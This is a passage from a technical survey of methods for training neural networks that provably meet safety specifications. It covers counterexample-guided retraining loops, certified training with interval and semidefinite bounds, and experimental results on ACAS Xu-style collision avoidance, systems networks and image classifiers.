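Even a wide box may contain no good solution. Anisimov and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees safety on the first task but doesn't guarantee that any policy in the box can reach the goal on either task. One way to continue training is to compute a new box around the current weights. With a fixed specification such as those of ACAS Xu, this wouldn't require stored data, but each new box would take another search and another certificate.

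Such a specification also covers a continuous region of inputs, so IBP would have to handle ranges of inputs and weights together. In the example with $a$ and $b$ near 2, treating the inputs from 0 to 1 as one interval gives output bounds of −2.25 and 2.25, and the certificate fails. Splitting that interval into ten pieces lets IBP certify a box around $a = b = 2$ with a half-width of at most 0.158, compared with 0.25 when each input is checked separately. The experiments with InterContiNet, locally invariant domains and SafeAdapt avoid this difficulty by certifying a finite list of inputs.

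## Experiments that alternate training with verification

Certified boxes need a safe starting network, which ordinary training rarely produces. An older, simpler approach doesn't need one. A program trains the network as usual and then runs a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program uses it to correct the next round of training. The loop ends when the verifier proves the network safe. This is the practical form of Kheterpal and Jeannin's exploration budget, since the weights may be unsafe in every round but the last. But the loop doesn't fix the number of unsafe steps in advance, and if it fails, there is no earlier safe network to fall back on.

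Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the loop as a way of replacing infinitely many constraints with a growing finite list. Let $g(\theta, x)$ be at least 0 exactly when the network's output at $x$ meets the specification. After $N$ counterexamples, training solves

$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x_i) \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N,$$

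and the verifier then searches all of $X$ for the input with the lowest $g$. Every safe network satisfies these $N$ constraints, so the minimum of this problem can't be higher than the minimum over the safe set. If the solution turns out to be safe, it is therefore also the best safe network. With a complete verifier and an exact solver, the loop would add nothing to the final loss beyond what the specification itself adds.

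Training programs rarely solve this problem exactly. Most add the counterexamples to the training data or to the loss, where they act as a penalty, so the argument no longer applies. Experiments are then needed to determine how much accuracy the network loses.

### Turning counterexamples into training data

A counterexample needs a correct output before the network can train on it. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) solve a quadratic program to find the allowed output closest to the network's own, and use that as the training target. If the network returns 10 where the specification allows at most 0, the target is 0. They then add random noise to the corrected example to make 20 more, and keep those that meet the specification.

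They tested the loop on a robot that shares a room with people and animals. The network has 28 inputs describing the scene and 8 outputs that score how appropriate each action would be, and it learns from 8,840 examples scored by human judges. One property requires mopping the floor to be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. The other compares two scenes and requires that mopping near a human never score higher than mopping near an animal. The verifier handles this comparison by encoding two copies of the network, which avoids the trouble SMLE had with comparisons between inputs.

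Zavatteri and colleagues trained five small networks (54 to 100 ReLUs) for each property at each of three learning rates, and all 30 runs produced a certified network.

| | Child property | Human and animal property |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, median and range | 23 (16 to 65) | 7 (2 to 136) |
| Total time | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 43 seconds to 14.3 hours |
| Test error before | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.059 to 0.063 |
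| Test error after | 0.061 to 0.067 | 0.066 to 0.161 |

The test error is the mean squared error on scores scaled between 0 and 1. Verification took at most 5% of the total time in 29 of the 30 runs, and about 65% in the remaining run, which used the largest network. Training usually took most of the time, partly because each round restarts from random weights and runs for up to 100 epochs.

The three runs with the most rounds on the second property also have the highest final errors. The longest run added 118,480 artificial examples, 13 for every real one. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the range of each scaled value, so many of these examples can't have looked much like real scenes. The rise in error there probably comes more from the added data than from the property.

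The small increases may also be worse than they look. Twelve of the 15 networks certified for the child property ended with an error of 0.066 or 0.067, and three networks had an error of 0.066 before the loop added anything. Such different networks may agree so closely because they all ignore their inputs and return average scores, which happens easily in deep, narrow ReLU networks. A constant network also satisfies the second property automatically. Zavatteri and colleagues don't give the error of a constant prediction, so this is only a suspicion. If it's right, a network whose error rose from 0.060 to 0.066 lost everything it had learned.

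### Forty networks for HorizontalCAS

Muraro applied the loop to HorizontalCAS, an open-source collision avoidance system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. It uses 40 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 248 ReLUs and three inputs (distance, bearing and relative heading). After 1,000 epochs of ordinary training, the program alternates single epochs with checks by the verifier Marabou. When a check fails, the program adds ten corrected examples per violated property to the original 53,792. The networks keep their weights from one round to the next, unlike the robot networks.

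| Property | Networks that needed retraining | Average rounds | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder near on the left: strong right | 39 of 40 | 11 | 0.87 |
| Intruder near on the right: strong left | 5 of 40 | 13 | 0.43 |
| Intruder head-on: not "clear of conflict" | 0 of 40 | none | none |
| Intruder far on the left: "clear of conflict" | 14 of 40 | 3 | 1.03 |
| Intruder far on the right: "clear of conflict" | 15 of 40 | 2 | 0.70 |
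| Intruder far ahead: "clear of conflict" | 40 of 40 | 7 | 1.18 |
| Strong left, after weak right | 8 of 8 | 44 | 2.02 |
| Strong right, after weak left | 8 of 8 | 45 | 1.31 |
| The first six together | 40 of 40 | 14 | 1.29 |

(The thesis prints the losses as "0.0087 percentage points" and so on, but its tables show that these are fractions, so the true figures are a hundred times larger.)

The loop added little time, with each round taking a few seconds compared with about 15 minutes for the original training. Accuracy fell, despite the abstract's claim of no impact. On average, the 40 networks chose the wrong advisory in 1.1% of cases before the loop and 2.4% after certification for six properties.

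The specification may not have caused the loss in accuracy. One network met the "far on the left" property after a single round, which had added ten examples to more than 50,000, and still lost 1.1 points. Ten examples are unlikely to have that effect, but the extra epoch may have disturbed weights that had settled, and the loop stops at the first certified network however accurate it is. Another network went through 50 rounds for the "near on the left" property and lost only 0.5 points. Retraining for the same number of epochs without any counterexamples would show how much of the loss comes from the extra training itself, but Muraro doesn't report such a control.

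The two properties that follow a weak advisory conflict somewhat with the lookup table that the networks imitate, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They also took by far the most rounds.

### Making the loop affordable in Ouroboros

Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, built a faster version of the loop for networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. Their five applications have different kinds of specification:

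- A learned index predicts where a database stores a key, and must be within 1,000 slots of the true position, even for keys that aren't in the database.
- A memory manager predicts how long a program will need a block of memory, and may be wrong by at most one of its lifetime classes.
- A cardinality estimator predicts how many rows a query returns, and must never predict more rows for a narrower query.
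- A latency predictor must never predict a faster response when more requests are waiting.
- A learned Bloom filter tests whether an item belongs to a set, with false positives on at most 2.5% of inputs.

For the Bloom filter, the verifier splits the input space into boxes and adds up the volume it has proved safe until the total passes the required share. For the two ordering specifications, it bounds the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If the lower bound is at least 0 throughout a region, the output can't fall there as the input rises. Where the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region and tries again.

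Ouroboros saves time in two main ways. Its verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, and the program samples more points around each, so one slow check yields more training data. Before each check, the program also tests the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If the network still fails them, training resumes without running the verifier. When the correct output is unknown, the program adds a loss such as $\max(f(x) - 10,\, 0)$, which only pushes the output back within its limit.

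The table gives times in seconds. The "plain loop" adds counterexamples without these improvements.

| Application | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned index | 34 | 47 | 47 | – | – |
| Memory manager | 5 | 175 | 25 | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Cardinality estimator | 19 | 114 | 43 | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Latency predictor | 3 | 90 | 47 | 96.1% | 97.7% |
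| Bloom filter | 1 | over 600 | 474 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Ouroboros produced a verified network for all five, while the plain loop ran out of time on the Bloom filter. Ouroboros took between 1.4 and 474 times as long as ordinary training. The slowdown was smallest for the learned index, whose main network met its specification after the first round of training. It was largest for the Bloom filter, where most of the extra time went toward lowering the false positive rate, which was 56.2% with ordinary training and 2.2% in the verified version.

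Accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the latency predictor's gain to the specification, since longer queues do mean longer waits and including that relationship in training helps the network. That's plausible, although the verified networks also trained for longer on more data.

These conditions are favourable because the networks have at most 13 inputs and Wei and colleagues simplified some of the original designs. With so few inputs, a moderate number of counterexamples can cover the region where a network fails. This is much harder for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

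### Counterexamples that come back

Fixing one counterexample can create another. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) call this a "whack-a-mole" problem and warn that it can trap training in an endless loop. They use it to motivate their own method and don't measure how often it happens.

The other experiments offer indirect evidence. Wei and colleagues introduced their early test because networks often reached the verifier without having learned the corrections from the previous round, so a network can still fail on the same counterexample after retraining. In one of Zavatteri and colleagues' runs, the verifier returned 50 counterexamples in each of the first three rounds, one in the fourth, 50 in each of the next two, and none in the seventh. The verifier could return at most 50, and every round began from new random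 weights, so the increase from one to 50 may be unrelated to the correction.

Muraro's networks keep their weights, which makes them a better test, but each case was run only once, so it is hard to tell interference between properties from chance. One network satisfied each of the six properties separately within five rounds. Certifying all six together took 38 rounds and lowered its accuracy from 99.5% to 91.4%, which suggests that the corrections undid each other. A different network took 57 rounds for one property alone and only 6 for all six.

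Even if no correction is undone, the loop may not end. For example, the earlier network computes $sx$ for inputs from 0 to 1, where the data favour $s = 1$ and the output may not exceed $\frac12$. If the verifier returns the worst input, $x = 1$, the next round sets $s$ to $\frac12$ and the loop ends. But a verifier that stops at the first violation might return $x = 0.75$. Training then lowers $s$ to 0.667, just enough for that input, and every input above 0.75 still violates the limit. If the next counterexamples are 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, $s$ falls to 0.571, 0.533 and ever closer to $\frac12$ without reaching it.

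Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop terminates for linear regression, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. They also prove that it can run forever with arbitrary counterexamples, or when a ReLU network must meet a specification over an unbounded set of inputs. They leave open whether it terminates for whole networks with bounded inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu. In their experiments on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, the risk of running forever with arbitrary counterexamples made no practical difference. Finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but stopping at the first one was consistently faster overall.

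Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop terminates with high probability because a large enough network can satisfy the property and, by results from learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. The argument has a gap, because such results bound the average error on inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, while a proof of safety must rule out violations on every input. A verifier also doesn't draw its counterexamples at random. None of the loops described here has been proved to terminate for a whole network.

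### A loss computed from the whole output set

Chung and Kousik compute the exact set of outputs that the network can produce from the allowed inputs, and push the whole set away from an unsafe region instead of correcting individual points. They represent the set as a *hybrid zonotope*, which is built from continuous variables between −1 and 1 and binary variables equal to −1 or 1, linked by linear equations. Each ReLU adds four continuous variables, three equations, and one binary variable indicating whether the ReLU is active. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of ReLUs, even though it may represent exponentially many pieces.

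Training also needs to know how far the network is from being safe. Suppose the input set shrinks or grows by a factor $r$, and let $r^*$ be the smallest factor at which its outputs still touch the unsafe region. The network is safe exactly when $r^* > 1$, so the loss is $1 - r^*$. For example, let the inputs run from −1 to 1 and let outputs of 0.5 or more be unsafe. For $f(x) = x$, the outputs touch the unsafe region at $r^* = 0.5$, and the loss is 0.5. For $f(x) = 0.4x$, $r^*$ is 1.25 and the loss is −0.25. (This is the definition in a later version of the paper. The January 2025 version, which the timings below come from, scales all the continuous variables, with the same threshold of 1.)

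Computing $r^*$ exactly requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is NP-hard. For the gradient, Chung and Kousik let the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1, which leaves a linear program they can solve quickly and differentiate. This relaxation can only lower the minimum, so it may show a collision even when the network is already safe. They therefore solve the exact version every ten training steps and stop training if it proves the network safe.

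Including the checks, ten training steps took 0.19 seconds with 10 ReLUs, 1.0 seconds with 20 and 3.0 seconds with 30, so tripling the number of ReLUs made training take 16 times as long. An earlier method by the same group took 947 seconds in total with 20 ReLUs and failed with 30. In the largest test, with 90 ReLUs and more complicated input and unsafe sets, the network became safe within 20 steps, which took 490 seconds. All the networks trained with the new method ended up safe, though Chung and Kousik caution that the method isn't guaranteed to find a solution even if one exists.

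In these experiments, Chung and Kousik first trained each network to approximate a function, then applied only the safety loss. They don't report how accurately the network approximated the function afterwards.

### How often to verify

The timings of the 90-ReLU test show how much the running time depends on the interval between checks. The exact check took 54.7 seconds at step 10, where it failed, and 195.0 seconds at step 20, where it succeeded. Solving the linear program took less than 0.1 seconds per step. The checks and the linear program account for only about 250 of the 490 seconds. If the rest was also spent on training steps, each step took about 12 seconds.

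Suppose the network first became safe at step 20 and would have stayed safe. The table uses the measured times for the checks at steps 10 and 20. When the program verifies every step, the table uses the average of those two times, 125 seconds, for each check. For a check at step 100, it uses 195 seconds.

| Interval between checks | Number of checks | Total time at 0.1 s per step | Total time at 12 s per step |
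|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 20 | 2,499 s | 2,738 s |
| 10 steps | 2 | 252 s | 490 s |
| 20 steps | 1 | 197 s | 436 s |
| 100 steps | 1 | 205 s | 1,398 s |

Verifying every step would have taken between five and ten times as long as verifying every tenth step. Waiting until step 100 adds almost no time if steps are fast, but more than triples the total time if each step takes 12 seconds.

In general, suppose that a run needs $T$ steps to become safe, each step takes $s$ seconds and each check $v$ seconds. With a check every $k$ steps, the program makes about $T/k$ checks and trains for about $k/2$ steps too long. The total is lowest near

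$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2Tv}{s}}.$$

With $T = 20$ and $v = 125$, this gives about 20 steps if $s$ is 12. If $s$ is 0.1, it gives 224 steps, which is longer than the run, so a single late check is best. Nobody knows $T$ beforehand, but because of the square root, a guess that is off by a factor of four changes $k$ by only a factor of two.

Frequent checks are more practical when each one is fast. In one of the robot runs, a check took 0.37 seconds on average and an epoch of training took at least 0.42, so checking after every epoch would less than double the time. A quick search for counterexamples can also replace many of the full checks. The search can show that a network is unsafe but can't prove it safe, so the full verifier has to run only when the search finds nothing. Boetius and colleagues found that such searches can make repair significantly faster.

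All of this assumes that only the finished network has to be safe. If every iterate has to be safe, a program that relies on separate checks must verify each proposed step and reject those that fail. In the 90-ReLU test, verification would take about two minutes per step, which a certified box avoids.

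## Experiments that put the verifier's bound into the loss

A fast, incomplete verifier needs little more computing time than a training step, so it can run on every batch. *Certified training* does this and minimises the verifier's bound by gradient descent. It doesn't need a safe starting network or a correct output for each counterexample. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, where the specification requires that no small change to an image alter the network's answer.

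### The loss on a region

Ordinary training measures the loss $\ell$ at each training input $x$ with label $y$. Certified training considers every input within a radius $\epsilon$ of $x$ in each coordinate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 lets every colour value shift by two of its 255 steps. The ideal objective is the worst loss in that region, averaged over the data:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big].$$

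Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes approximations from both sides. *Adversarial training* searches the region for a bad input by gradient ascent and trains on the loss there, which can't exceed the maximum. Certified training uses a verifier's bound, which can't fall below it. Let $\underline z_i$ be a proven lower bound on the lead of the right class over class $i$ anywhere in the region. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the bounded loss is

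$$\bar\ell(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline z_i}\Big).$$

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 at $x$, so the ordinary loss is 0.13. If the verifier can prove only that the lead stays above −1 throughout the region, the bounded loss is 1.31. Once every $\underline z_i$ is positive, the verifier has proved that the answer is the same everywhere in the region.

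Minimising a loose bound can change a network that is already safe. In the earlier example with two identical hidden units and output weights $a = b = 2$, the output is always 0, which is within the limit of $\frac12$, but IBP returns the range from −2 to 2. Penalising the bound's excess over the limit reduces both weights to $\frac12$.

### Starting with a small region

IBP's bounds widen so quickly from layer to layer that, when training begins, the bounded loss at the full radius depends very little on the images. Training therefore starts with a radius near 0 and raises it gradually. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared the main methods in a single code base and, on CIFAR-10, raised the radius over 80 of 160 epochs to reach 2/255 and over 120 of 240 epochs to reach 8/255.

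The first version of IBP training needed hundreds of epochs for this phase. Later work shortened it by starting from smaller random weights and adding a penalty on exploding bounds. The original method also mixed the two losses,

$$\kappa\,\ell(x,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\bar\ell(x,y),$$

and lowered $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 as the radius grew. Later researchers dropped the mixture as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that this was a mistake, and that IBP gives better results when the ordinary loss keeps more weight for longer.

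A verifier's results can also determine how the radius changes during training. *BernBRS* (2026) starts the radius at a tenth of its target. After each epoch, it multiplies the radius by 1.25 if the network's certified accuracy on 2,000 images is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. Those images come from the test set, which makes the final test results harder to interpret.

The bounded loss acts as a penalty, so training with it doesn't guarantee that the network is safe during or after training. Researchers verify the final network image by image and report its *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly throughout the region. If the certified accuracy is 64%, the other 36% of the images have no such proof. A proof for one photograph also doesn't extend to new ones.

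### Accuracy and training time

Four methods account for most of the comparisons:

- **IBP** trains on interval bounds alone.
- **CROWN-IBP** uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter, linear bounds for the output.
- **SABR** looks for an adversarial input and applies IBP to a smaller box around it.
- **MTL-IBP** takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to certify the network even when its training loss is low.

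The table gives accuracies in percent. The first three columns of numbers come from Mao and colleagues, who used the same seven-layer network throughout. The last two come from Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned each method with 300 training runs per dataset and radius. "Standard" accuracy is measured on unchanged images.

| Data and radius | Method | Standard | Certified | Training time | Standard, retuned | Certified, retuned |
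|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 91.3 | – | – | – | – |
| | Adversarial | 88.7 | about 0 | 7.8 hours | – | – |
| | IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 3.3 hours | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 57.1 | 7.5 hours | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 6.7 hours | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 10.0 hours | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 91.3 | – | – | – | – |
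| | Adversarial | 78.7 | about 0 | 17.8 hours | – | – |
| | IBP | 48.5 | 35.3 | 3.1 hours | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 | 32.6 | 5.8 hours | 52.5 | 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 | 35.3 | 11.4 hours | 56.1 | 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 | 35.4 | 6.1 hours | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | 48.0 | – | – | – | – |
| | Adversarial | 46.8 | about 0 | 27.8 hours | – | – |
| | IBP | 26.8 | 19.8 | 18.6 hours | 32.1 | 21.6 |
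| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 | 22.1 | 55.6 hours | 30.8 | 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 | 21.0 | 30.6 hours | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 | 27.7 | 41.7 hours | 39.8 | 30.7 |

(Mao and colleagues ran the two CIFAR-10 settings on different graphics cards, so their times aren't comparable with each other.)

On CIFAR-10, even the most accurate certified networks lose about 11 points of standard accuracy at the smaller radius and 35 at the larger. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the drop is at least 6 points from a much lower starting accuracy. The drop is far smaller on easy tasks. On MNIST digits with a radius of 0.1, ordinary training reached 99.5% standard accuracy, and one certified method reached 99.2%, with a certified accuracy of 98.5%.

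On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowered it by another 9.9. Yet the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 72.4% of test images, compared with 67.7% for MTL-IBP. It seems to meet the specification on more images, although the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so 72.4% is an upper limit. If the true figure is close to that, most of the lost accuracy comes from making the network provable, and little comes from the specification itself.

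This suggests using the adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma adds a term to the loss that pulls the certified network's hidden features towards the teacher's. He reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, and that the certified networks have far higher certified accuracy than their teacher.

Mao and colleagues don't report a time for ordinary training. They count a batch of IBP as twice the work of an ordinary batch and a batch of CROWN-IBP as four times, so ordinary training would take under two hours where IBP took 3.3. These counts are rough, since by the same method MTL-IBP should take 13 times as long to train as IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but it took three times as long.

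### How much of the progress was tuning

Much of the work on certified training before 2025 compared new methods with published figures for older ones, whose settings had been tuned less carefully. Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods with the same procedure. Kaulen and colleagues went further and searched for the best certified accuracy at each level of standard accuracy, because a single setting can favour one method by chance. The table shows how many percentage points higher MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was than that of the older methods.

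| MTL-IBP compared with | As first published | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| IBP, Tiny ImageNet at 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

At small radii, most of MTL-IBP's advantage over IBP is therefore real. At 8/255, MTL-IBP had hardly any advantage in certified accuracy, and its advantage in standard accuracy shrank. Mao and colleagues reported a standard accuracy 5.8 points above IBP's, but Kaulen and colleagues found an IBP network that was only 1.6 points behind and had nearly the same certified accuracy as MTL-IBP. More than half of the gap between MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP at 2/255, however, came from tuning.

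All these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate validation images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They also trained each candidate only once during the search, which favours lucky runs. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a point.

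The six certified methods that Mao and colleagues trained also tend to fail on the same images. Of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 2,350 were not certified at 2/255 by any of the six. If the failures had been independent, that number would have been 35. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, but all six methods rely on IBP, so a shared weakness in the verifier could also explain the overlap.

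### Loose bounds in training, exact proofs afterwards

At small radii, the best networks are trained with very little weight on the bound. Mao and colleagues' best MTL-IBP setting for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gives 1% of the weight to the IBP loss and 99% to the adversarial loss. IBP alone certifies only 0.6% of the test images for the resulting network, while a complete verifier with a time limit certifies 64.4%. For the network trained purely on IBP bounds, the two figures are 54.2% and 56.0%.

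Even a small weight on the bound makes exact verification much easier. A complete verifier has to split cases only for ReLUs that can switch state within the region, and in the MTL-IBP network these make up 1.5% to 3.4% of the total. Certifying that network still took about 75 hours, compared with 10 hours of training. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100, which reduced the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the same networks on the front. They recommend training networks that a fast verifier can certify, rather than running longer searches to gain a few more certificates.

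Loose bounds used as a mild penalty can steer training towards networks that a stronger verifier can verify. The final network's accuracy therefore depends less on the verifier used during training than it does with a certified box, which requires the loose verifier to certify every set of weights.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Training with IBP long produced the best results, even though IBP has the loosest bounds of the usual verifiers. This is surprising because a loose bound shrinks the certified set, so a tighter one should produce better networks. According to Mao and colleagues, Jovanović and colleagues (2022) attributed this paradox to discontinuity and sensitivity in the loss.

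A single ReLU shows how a discontinuity arises. Suppose its input $z$ lies between −1 and $u$. Many verifiers enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. A common rule takes 0 as the lower line if $u$ is below 1 and $z$ itself if $u$ is above 1, whichever leaves the smaller area. At $u = 0.99$ the lower bound on the output is 0, and at $u = 1.01$ it is −1. A tiny change in an earlier weight can therefore shift the bound by 1, and the gradient on either side gives no warning of it. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases. (The linear bounds are still tighter across most whole networks, because they keep track of how units depend on the same inputs.)

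The upper line causes a different problem. It runs from 0 at the lowest input $l$ to $u$ at the highest input $u$, so its slope is $u/(u-l)$, and both $u$ and $l$ depend on all the earlier weights. Over many layers, these ratios can make the gradient change sharply from one step to the next. With IBP, by contrast, the bounds are piecewise linear in any single weight.

The retuned results make the paradox look less general. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP had no higher certified accuracy than IBP, in line with the paradox. At 2/255, it beat IBP by about 5 points in certified accuracy and 7 in standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues also tuned the weight of the tighter bound relative to the IBP bound. A high weight at the end of the ramp-up worked best at 2/255, while a weight near zero was essential at 8/255. So tighter bounds may help on small regions and hurt on larger ones, though this evidence covers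 only one of the tighter verifiers.

Balauca and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the obstacle by smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise, which turns its jumps into slopes. Mao and colleagues list this among attempts to mitigate the paradox, but still describe interval bounds as the most effective for training.

Restricting the network can also tighten a bound, without improving the verifier. Mao and colleagues took a local linear approximation of each network and divided the width of the best possible bounds by the width of IBP's bounds. Training on IBP raises this ratio by constraining the weights. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had ratios close to 0, so IBP's bounds on them were very loose. Large radii showed no clear pattern.

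### Convergence and expressive power

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves a convergence theorem for IBP training of a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights and a logistic loss. If the network is wide enough and the radius small enough, gradient descent reaches zero certified error on the training examples with high probability, and the loss shrinks by a constant factor per step. The bound alone therefore doesn't prevent fast convergence. But the theorem doesn't cover deep networks or large radii, and a certified accuracy of 35% on CIFAR-10 suggests that training there is far from the theorem's conditions. The theorem also concerns only the end of training, so it doesn't guarantee that the network is safe at earlier steps.

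What interval bounds can certify has limits that no amount of training removes. The larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The output never exceeds 1, but IBP adds the largest value of each term and returns 2. Another network might compute the same function with better bounds, but Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no ReLU network computes this maximum with exact bounds on every box, even under the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. An earlier theorem shows, however, that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired with nearly exact interval bounds. The construction can need an enormous number of units, so for a network of fixed size the loss from an incomplete verifier may be large.

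### Specifications over large regions

The ACAS Xu properties cover large input regions instead of tiny boxes around examples. ART, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends bounded losses to this case by splitting the input region. It computes output bounds on each piece, adds to the training loss the amount by which these bounds violate the specification, and keeps splitting the pieces with the largest violations. If this violation reaches zero on every piece, the network provably satisfies the specification.

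Splitting reduces the pressure on the weights. In the example with $a = b = 2$, cutting the input interval into four equal pieces narrows IBP's bounds on each piece to $-\frac12$ and $\frac12$, so the loss is zero and the weights can stay as they are. ART lost nearly 6 points of accuracy on ACAS Xu, possibly because bounds that were still too loose put pressure on the weights. The ordinary and bounded losses may also have conflicted during retraining.

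In many dimensions, splitting takes too many pieces, and a tighter bound becomes worth its computing time. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, trained with *semidefinite* bounds. For an input $t$, the output $z$ of a ReLU is the only number that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge t, \qquad z(z - t) = 0.$$

Let $v$ be the vector that contains a 1, the inputs and all the hidden values, and let $P = vv^\top$ be the matrix of their products. The ReLU conditions are then linear in the entries of $P$. The difficult requirement is that $P$ comes from a single vector. Replacing it with the weaker condition that $P$ is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues) gives a convex problem whose maximum is an upper bound on the network's output.

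Solving this problem from scratch after every gradient step would be slow, so Soletskyi and Dalrymple use its dual, a minimisation problem in which any feasible point gives a valid bound. The program improves the dual variables until they are nearly feasible, takes one gradient step on the weights and repeats. The bounds during training are approximate, so a separate solver recomputes the bound at the end. If the tolerance for near feasibility is too loose, the final network is unsafe.

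The test used points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network had to tell the spheres apart, and its output had to be at most 0 everywhere inside the smaller one, so that it could never misclassify an inner point. Each network had two hidden layers with three times as many units as inputs.

| Input dimensions | Accuracy | Training time | Time to verify with semidefinite bound | Time to verify with α,β-CROWN |
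|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

The verifier proved that every network classifies all inner points correctly. Half the data come from each sphere, so an accuracy of 91.8% means that the network misclassified about 16% of the outer points. The specification doesn't require these errors. Soletskyi and Dalrymple note that a classifier can be both perfect and safe, but that its weights then become too large for incomplete verifiers, including theirs, to certify it. In the three-term split of the loss gap, the specification cost is therefore zero, and the lost accuracy comes from the verifier and from training.

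When they replaced the spheres with the surfaces of two cubes, accuracy dropped from 98.6% in two dimensions to 61.7% in five. They suspect the bound became too loose to guide training. For wide networks with random weights, they prove that the semidefinite bound over a ball doesn't grow with the number of dimensions $d$, while over a cube their upper limit on it grows with $\sqrt d$. Bounds from linear relaxations grow at least in proportion to $d$ for both shapes. Loose bounds may be good enough for a small box around a photograph, but on regions this large, whether training works at all seems to depend on how tight the bound is.

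A training program can also turn a logical specification into a loss without a verifier. One such translation, Gödel fuzzy logic, gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, and the degree of "A or B" is the larger. If A is true to degree 0.9 and B to degree 0.4, then "A and B" has degree 0.4, and the gradient comes only from B.

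In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) used this logic for a small robot car that follows a Lego road. The network finds the centre of the road in a camera image of 112 by 112 pixels, and small changes to the image must not change its answer much. For each training image, the program searched for a change that violated this condition and added the violation to the prediction error. After 100 epochs on 385 images, the network met the condition far more often than one trained on the data alone.

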